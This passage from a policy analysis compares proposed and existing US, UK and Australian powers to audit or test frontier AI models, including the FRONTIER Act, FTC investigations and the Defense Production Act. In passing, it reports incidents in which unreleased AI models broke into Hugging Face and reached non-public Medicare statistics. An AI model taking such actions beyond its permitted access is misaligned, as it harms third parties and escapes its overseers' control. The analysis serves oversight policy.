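The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar compliance audit nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. Its sponsors are already rewriting part of it.

The July text classifies companies by spending as well as revenue. Over the previous 36 months, a "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counting its affiliates. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, presents the spending threshold as a way to spare smaller innovators. But a company must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory that spends vast sums but has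 almost no revenue would escape audits under this bill too.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the Act.

Section 4 requires every large developer to retain an independent auditor within a year of enactment, and annually after that. Much of the wording matches the Illinois statute, including the rules on note-taking and locked-room review. Three differences favour the federal auditor:

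- The developer must give timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. The auditor can therefore question the engineer who ran the bioweapons test as well as read the file.
- The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, so a developer would have less room to pass the audit by promising very little.
- The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a new one. A developer that refused the audit for a year would risk $365 million, and a court could also order it to comply.

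The text is inconsistent about who may read the full report. One clause requires the developer to give the Under Secretary and the US attorney general a redacted copy. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Together, these clauses probably give the Under Secretary the whole report and the attorney general only part of it, which is odd because the attorney general has to bring the case.

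### Adequacy assessments by licensed organizations

Very large developers would face a more demanding review in addition to the compliance audit. Section 5 would require each of them to retain an IVO, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess continually whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. No American statute has required such an assessment of a frontier developer. An IVO would be expected to report, for example, that a developer's bioweapons test was too easy.

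To get a licence, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete or a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the latter case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out, so it has a strong reason to record the problems it finds in writing.

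The bill would, however, make licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. Claimants would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would risk certifying a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, but under the bill the threat of losing their licence would be almost the only incentive for IVOs to be careful.

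#### What counts as good enough

The IVO measures a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

In its simplest form this is an expected-value test. A model passes if B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. If a model has an expected benefit of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion. The model passes easily, though many people would consider that risk intolerable. The test also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them, so the company's customers might get most of the $50 billion while strangers bear the risk.

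The bill does not require this arithmetic, and an IVO could give catastrophes extra weight or treat the probabilities as too uncertain to multiply. Since applicants propose their own methods and the Under Secretary approves them, most of the argument about what is safe enough would take place during licensing. Two IVOs with different approved methods might judge the same model differently, and the developer would choose between them.

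#### Access and reporting

The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. Any security restrictions must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, which is a stricter standard than the one for compliance audit protocols. If a restriction materially limits the IVO's work, the IVO must describe it in its report. The bill expressly covers risks from models that the company uses only internally, so OpenAI could not have argued, as it might in Europe, that the research model in the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law's scope.

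Section 5 does not mention model weights. They could easily count as part of a developer's "systems", but a company might dispute that. Section 9, which limits state law, does list weights, along with training data and source code, among the things a state could no longer make developers disclose to an auditor. Copying that list into section 5 would settle the question.

An IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold it from the Under Secretary. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its own account with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. Government officials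 can challenge the redactions and demand the unredacted text.

Outside this schedule, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days if it finds that an earlier favourable judgment no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings or follow up a serious incident. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have qualified, because the bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Illinois law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

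The bill penalises a developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to report, but does not clearly penalise the developer for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. A company could reply to the recommendations that it intends to do very little, receive a damning opinion from the IVO, forward that opinion on time and face no penalty. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap, but Congress could close it more reliably in the statute.

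A very large developer would also not have to meet the assessment requirement until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on the work. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If no organization qualifies, or the Under Secretary delays, the requirement may never take effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number and independence of licensed IVOs, which would make any delay public.

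### Emergency orders

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Section 8 would then let the secretary suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could also act without a referral or an audit, whereas the European Commission must evaluate the model first.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary finds there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. The developer can request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary must then produce adequate evidence for the order. Courts cannot review an order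 until it is final, except on constitutional claims.

Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violate an order face up to ten years in prison. An order suspending a model also covers modified versions of it, including fine-tuned versions released under a new name, and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is already only a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a model with a material chance of helping a terrorist cause mass harm next year presents that risk today. The secretary's power would then probably cover many frontier models, although a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

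Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but another agency that discovered the danger first would have to persuade the secretary of commerce to act.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal alternative

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government do the testing itself, through an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and supply code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million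 a day.

This bill has no revenue test, so it would cover the well-funded start-up that both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act leave out. It also explicitly mentions model weights, and it does not rely on the market for private assessors, which barely exists. But the department would have to recruit people who can test the best models in the world, and an IVO with access to staff and records is much better placed to find out whether a company ignores its own safety team. The strongest system would probably combine the two proposals, with government testers checking the most dangerous capabilities and private assessors examining the company.

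### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act combines stronger audits with limits on state law. Section 9(b) of the July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their control over government purchasing.

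The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause. Illinois could still argue that its audit is not a "new" obligation, because it enacted its law before Congress acted. The sponsors' summary and the ban on enforcing state laws both weaken that argument, and Illinois would probably lose, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by deleting or defining "new".

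The July text would also remove state duties before federal ones replace them. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply on enactment, but developers would have a year to arrange their first compliance audit. If this text became law on 1 June 2027, Illinois would lose the audits due to begin in January 2028, and no federal audit would be due until June 2028. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal Act, which would partly offset the loss but not replace the missing audits.

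#### From a ceiling to a floor

Preemption was part of the bargain from the start. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, motivated her to join him. Their June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

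The July bill covered fewer subjects but dropped the three-year limit, so preemption would have been permanent. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that instead proposes what it calls "floor preemption", under which the federal Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has not released the full text.

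A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The Illinois law covers some companies that spend too little on AI to count as large under the federal bill, but it gives auditors weaker access and sets much smaller penalties. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might well find the Illinois law less protective and strike down its audit requirement. If it compared them provision by provision, the requirement could survive for the companies that the federal audit doesn't cover. The bill's final text needs to specify which comparison applies and who makes it.

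#### Industry, privacy advocates and state legislators

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses in particular and might drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

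CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, predates the FRONTIER Act, and covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what auditing a few very rich developers would cost.

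Illinois has already dealt with much of the duplication for those developers. Section 17 of SB 315 lets a company comply by following a federal law that requires independent audits and incident reports, if the state has designated that law as substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer covered by the FRONTIER Act could then satisfy both governments with one audit. If other states copied section 17 along with the audit requirement, the patchwork argument would lose most of its force here.

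Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then apply ordinary conflict preemption, which displaces a state rule only when it conflicts with federal law. EPIC has also opposed the administration's attempts to override state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws, but Butler says the president has no authority to "eliminate" them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

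In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill, HB 286, died after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports, so the July version of section 9(b) would block most of it.

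At the December panel, Fiefia was still criticizing the three-year clause from the June draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The permanent ban that replaced the clause in July ought to worry him more. His broader position is closer to the sponsors' than this criticism suggests. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly how section 9 divides responsibility. But he also plans to reintroduce his bill, presumably because the federal government has not yet addressed those risks.

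### Prospects in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely because its text is still changing. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

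Those numbers make the floor more likely. Broad preemption was unpopular even in the Republican-controlled Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But 56 senators are too few to overcome a filibuster, which takes 60 votes, and neither majority could override a veto without dozens of Republicans in the House and at least 11 in the Senate. President Trump's administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would be hard to reconcile with a law that lets Illinois and California demand more.

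Obernolte's support is also uncertain. He wanted a national rule in exchange for federal audits, and the floor takes away much of what he bargained for. The most likely compromise would keep state audits that go further than the federal one and let developers meet both requirements with a single report, as Illinois already allows. If the talks fail, the states may well act first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and states could copy SB 315.

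### The audit laws compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The entries for the FRONTIER Act follow the July text.

| Law and status | Whom it binds | What triggers the audit | Access | Who examines | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Annual duty | Materials reasonably necessary; no stated right to interviews or model access | Private auditor the developer hires; no licence needed | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
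| California SB 53: in force | No audit duty | None | None | Nobody | No audit to refuse |
| New York RAISE Act: enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | No audit duty | None | None | Nobody | No audit to refuse |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: enacted | No developer has to hire an auditor | None | None | The laws concern IVOs and registered evaluators | No audit to refuse |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 compliance audit: bill | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Annual duty, starting within a year of enactment | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Private auditor the developer hires; no licence needed | Up to $1 million a day; court order |
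| FRONTIER Act, section 5 adequacy assessment: bill | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing, with reports at least every six months; extra assessments on federal order | Unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems | Federally licensed IVO the developer hires | Up to $1 million a day; court order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as introduced in 2025 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Mandatory federal programme; compliance required for release | Code, training data and weights on request | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day; no release |

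## What US federal and state investigators can already demand

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. But investigators can use older, general powers to demand documents and sworn testimony from an AI company, as they could from a bank or a carmaker. None of these powers explicitly covers testing an AI model, so an agency that wanted to run its own test would have to persuade a court that a broader term, such as "inspection", includes it.

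### The Federal Trade Commission's reports and demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business and conduct, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes a recent example, in which the FTC ordered nine companies on 28 October 2026 to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The companies had 45 days to answer, and the orders covered chats, texts and employees' own devices.

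The FTC was partly repeating a 2024 study, which it said had questioned only consultancies and "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". A study of AI safety could fail the same way if it questioned only outside evaluators, most of whom see what developers choose to show them.

When the FTC suspects a violation, it can use a stronger tool, the civil investigative demand under section 20 of the FTC Act. It can require anyone who may have relevant material to produce documents and "tangible things", answer written questions under oath, and testify. An FTC investigator questions the witness in private, with the witness's lawyer present, and the witness can refuse to answer only by claiming a legal right or privilege. The FTC can therefore question an engineer who tested a model for bioweapons risks, which the European Commission has no express power to do when it investigates a model.

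Section 9 of the FTC Act gives the agency access "at all reasonable times" to examine and copy documentary evidence, according to the U.S. Code's *Documentary evidence; depositions; witnesses*. But when the agency investigates unfair or deceptive practices, section 20 requires it to use civil investigative demands. Even where section 9 applies, the right to copy documents does not include a right to operate a model.

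### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation into the dangers AI poses to consumers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July.

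*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. Section 20 applies to any legal entity that may hold relevant information, even a nonprofit evaluator that is an unlikely defendant in a consumer protection case, and METR has studied the incidents at both companies. This could make evaluators' work harder, because a developer's lawyers will want to control what an evaluator writes down if those notes can end up in a federal investigation.

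On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing the same day and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. By 4 November the FTC had announced no action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación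 sobre la seguridad* (2026).

The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, in which the FTC would compare what a company told the public about safety with what it did. This resembles a compliance audit of a safety framework, except that the examiner can put staff under oath. The FTC could also argue that weak safeguards are themselves unfair. To do so, it would have to show that they cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This is harder to prove when the victims of an escaped agent are another AI company and some government websites.

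Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is unlikely to accept that an agent acted on its own. He says incident logs show the systems following instructions, and he wants companies to answer for harm their products cause. He also co-chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix the problems. A task force cannot fine a developer that ignores its announcement, so the government would need a statute to enforce the mandate.

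### Outside assessments under FTC consent orders

An FTC investigation often ends in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years and carries penalties for violations. Many privacy orders require the company to hire an outside assessor at regular intervals. This is the FTC's closest equivalent to a recurring audit, but the company must first agree to it or lose a case.

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook shows how such assessments can go wrong. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy, and the order required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy controls every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments and could question employees, inspect records and test whether controls operated as Facebook described them. But the order did not list systems or records that PwC could insist on seeing, and PwC built its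 assessment around controls that Facebook's management had identified.

PwC concluded that the controls were effective between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data covered up to 87 million people. An assessor that starts from management's list of controls can give a company a clean report despite a serious failure that the list doesn't cover.

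The FTC fixed much of this in a 2019 settlement, which cost Facebook $5 billion. The assessor must now gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove one it considers unsuitable. In 2023 the agency said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme.

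A similar order against an AI developer could give an assessor access to staff, incident logs and unreleased models. The FTC would need to link those terms to the violation it alleged, so a case about misleading chatbot advertisements would be a weak basis for testing an internal research model.

### The Defense Production Act

The president has a broader power to inspect companies under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. The president does not have to suspect a violation, but the information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Officials must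 also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and make sure no responsible agency already has adequate data.

President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for AI reporting in his executive order of October 2023. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their own adversarial tests. The order gave the government no right to test the models itself. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

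Trump's revocation ended the reporting programme but did not change the statute. Section 705 is very probably still in force. Congress extends the Act for limited periods, and on 22 October 2026 Trump invoked another part of it to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Section 705 also provides that it lasts for two years after the Act expires, although a company might argue that the Act's general termination clause cuts this short. If Section 705 were unavailable, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President* contains an almost identical power for administering several chapters of defence law.

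A president could therefore bring back the 2023 reports with a new order. Opponents would probably object that ordinary AI development has too little to do with the Act's national defence purposes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have kept expanding the definition of national defence to subsidize favoured industries. That history helps the government, because a model that can assist with bioweapons or cyberattacks is more clearly connected to defence than many products presidents have already supported.

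### Congressional subpoenas

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and their committees' subpoena powers on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects many such promises to investigate, though they may not lead to subpoenas.

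Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote the bill for government testing of frontier models, will chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. On 5 November he asked Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others for records of their donations to Trump's White House ballroom, and warned of possible subpoenas in January. Companies had ignored earlier requests or failed to provide documents, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. From January his subcommittee could subpoena a developer's incident logs and question its chief executive under oath, if the inquiry served a legislative purpose.

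Making an unwilling company comply takes longer. Congress can hold it in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can sue instead. In October 2015 Blumenthal's future subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified ads website, and he refused to produce many of the documents it demanded. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to sue him, and a judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena. A vote to sue an AI developer might be much closer. The minority can filibuster it, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans.

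### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce state consumer protection laws, and most can demand documents and sworn answers before they sue. Some can also examine products. The Illinois Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general examine "any merchandise or sample thereof" during an investigation, and defines merchandise to include services and "intangibles". A chatbot sold to the public fits that definition. This may be the clearest legal basis for compelling a test of a released AI product, although a court might reject a demand for the model's weights.

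Once an attorney general sues, federal court rules also let each side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" relevant material that the other side holds, and state courts have similar rules. Judges can set conditions to protect secrets. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, for instance, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on secured machines. A state that accuses a developer of misrepresenting a chatbot's safety could ask to test the chatbot under similar conditions.

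Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The motion was still pending in November. If the judge granted it, the order would in effect compel an audit without any audit statute. But the judge would have to connect supervision of all future models to past statements about ChatGPT, and might well prefer a narrower order about the product that allegedly harmed the children.

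Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want penalties and an order that would stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. If the judge granted the order, the court would need a way to check compliance, presumably with outside experts, but the field has no accepted test for alignment. More states may join, since Democrats gained attorney general offices in five states in November, including Texas and Ohio. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, so the pressure on OpenAI comes from both parties.

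### Government contracts

A government agency can also get access to a model by buying it. The standard federal clause for commercial products lets the government inspect or test what a contractor has "tendered for acceptance". The clause for goods made to order also allows tests during manufacture. Neither covers a model that the contractor has not agreed to supply, so an agency that wants to test unreleased models must negotiate for that right.

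Contracts give the government considerable leverage over companies that want its business, but officials can use that leverage for purposes other than audits. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude, and in February 2026 it gave Anthropic an ultimatum, with the Defense Production Act as part of the pressure (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). A buyer with that aim has little reason to write strict safety tests into the contract, and a developer can always decline to sell.

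### Trying to test an unreleased model

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to put its own questions about pathogens to a version without safeguards of a model that a developer has trained but not released, and the developer has declined CAISI's voluntary testing. The table shows what the department, or another body that took up the case, could get. Except for the Backpage figure, the times are rough estimates that assume the developer fights in court.

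| Power | What the text clearly allows | What a court would have to accept for a test | Time if the developer resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC section 6(b) | Written reports on tests already run | That a "report" can require a new test | Several months to more than a year |
| FTC section 20 | Test records, written answers, testimony | That "tangible things" include weights, and that the FTC may run them | Six months to two years |
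| FTC consent order | Whatever assessments the order specifies | That tests of this model relate to the violation | Probably years, unless the company settles |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports, records, testimony, inspection of premises | That "inspection" of "property" includes running a model | Weeks for an early order, a year or more with appeals |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | That a power to obtain evidence includes operating the model | Ten months in the Backpage case |
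| Illinois attorney general | Documents, testimony, examination of merchandise | That an unreleased model is merchandise | Several months to more than a year |
| Procurement contract | Tests the contract provides for | Nothing, if the contract covers this model | No court order; the developer may walk away |

The department's best option is its inspection power under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A copy of a model is plausibly the developer's property, and reading billions of weights would tell an inspector almost nothing, so the department could argue that a useful inspection requires running the model. The developer would answer that by "inspection" Congress meant looking at factories and ledgers. It would have a stronger objection to removing the model's safeguards, because that would require it to make something new. The department would also have to show that its pathogen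 test helps to administer the Act, and the Fourth Amendment would limit how it carried out the inspection.

Section 705's enforcement clause lets a court order a person who defies a subpoena to testify or produce documents, but it does not mention inspections. To enforce an inspection, the government would need section 706, which lets courts issue injunctions against violations of the Act. A judge who accepted the government's reading could act within weeks, though an appeals court might suspend the order. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would care about the prison term.

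The FTC would face a longer dispute over wording. It could ask for a drive containing the weights as a "tangible thing" and run the model on government computers, but the developer would point out that section 20, unlike the federal rules for lawsuits, does not mention testing. The developer could also ask how a model that nobody has bought has deceived or injured a consumer. The FTC would have a better answer if the company had publicly promised to test the model before release, or if the model had already escaped and done damage.

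The developer normally has 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. The FTC's own rules give it 40 days to decide, and the deadline for complying with the disputed parts is paused in the meantime. If the developer still refuses, the FTC must ask a district court for an order, which the developer can appeal. The developer is in contempt only if it disobeys a final court order. Developers release new models every few months, so the public might be using the model before the FTC has the right to test it.

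The department could get the developer's own test results much sooner, and could question the people who ran the tests under oath. Alarming results might be enough to justify a warning without the department running its own test. But if the developer had used easy questions, the records would show only that the model had passed them. An expert could criticize the questions, but without access to the model, nobody in government could find out how it would answer harder ones.

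## The United Kingdom, Australia, China and South Korea

The British government has a large team that tests frontier models, but no law requires developers to work with it. Australia has announced that it will make independent evaluation compulsory, though it has not settled the details. China and South Korea already have inspection powers in force, but neither country's AI rules clearly provide for testing a model that its developer has not released, a power that American investigators also lack.

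### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, has no statute of its own. It works through ordinary executive powers, which let ministers sign agreements with companies and hire scientists with money Parliament has voted. It has over a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by the AI minister, Narayan (2026). Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

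According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute has tested more than 30 models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has prompted changes before release. Developers therefore benefit from free expert testing.

A developer that refuses breaks no law and pays no fine. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 some developers did not give the institute their models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name the companies responsible. Naming them would be a weak penalty, but ministers could do it without legislation.

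Regulators can compel some examinations of products already on sale. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can make a company demonstrate how its service works, or pay for a report by an outside expert. A minister told the Commons in May 2026 that the government had taken powers to regulate chatbots outside the existing rules, according to Westminster Brief. But online safety law is mainly about illegal content and children, which is a poor basis for testing an unreleased model's knowledge of pathogens. (The competition authority has separate powers over dominant companies.)

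### Proposals for a British statute

In July 2024 the UK government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, no bill had appeared, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Existing law applies mostly when someone uses an AI system, so it burdens the user more than the designer. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that regulators cannot test a system before release or block one they consider too dangerous. The committee wants a single independent statutory body that can set codes of practice and punish violations. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would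 need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. This could work as a compelled audit, because a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before selling such a system. But the committee did not draft clauses, so it is unclear whether approval would involve testing the model or reading the developer's paperwork.

Others, speaking at an event in Parliament on 7 September, asked for a legal basis for AISI itself and licences for advanced AI, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*.

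In November a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took a different view. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, enforced by a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, that regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and stop a release. The rules would apply during development, so they would cover internal models of the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

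One good reason to keep the two bodies apart is that engineers talk more freely to a scientist than to somebody who can fine their employer. AISI might lose much of what it now learns if every conversation could end in a penalty. But the regulator would begin with legal powers and little expertise. It would need AISI's findings to use those powers well, and developers would soon realize that anything they told AISI might reach the regulator. The bill would have to specify what information the two may share.

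Ministers have not committed themselves. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The government's reply to the human rights committee was due in mid-November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, but he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk. A backbencher's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is also before Parliament, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

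### Australia after the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company has said the model did not reach personal health records.

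Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is a serious problem for any audit power that depends on suspicion, because the Australian authorities had no reason to suspect anything.

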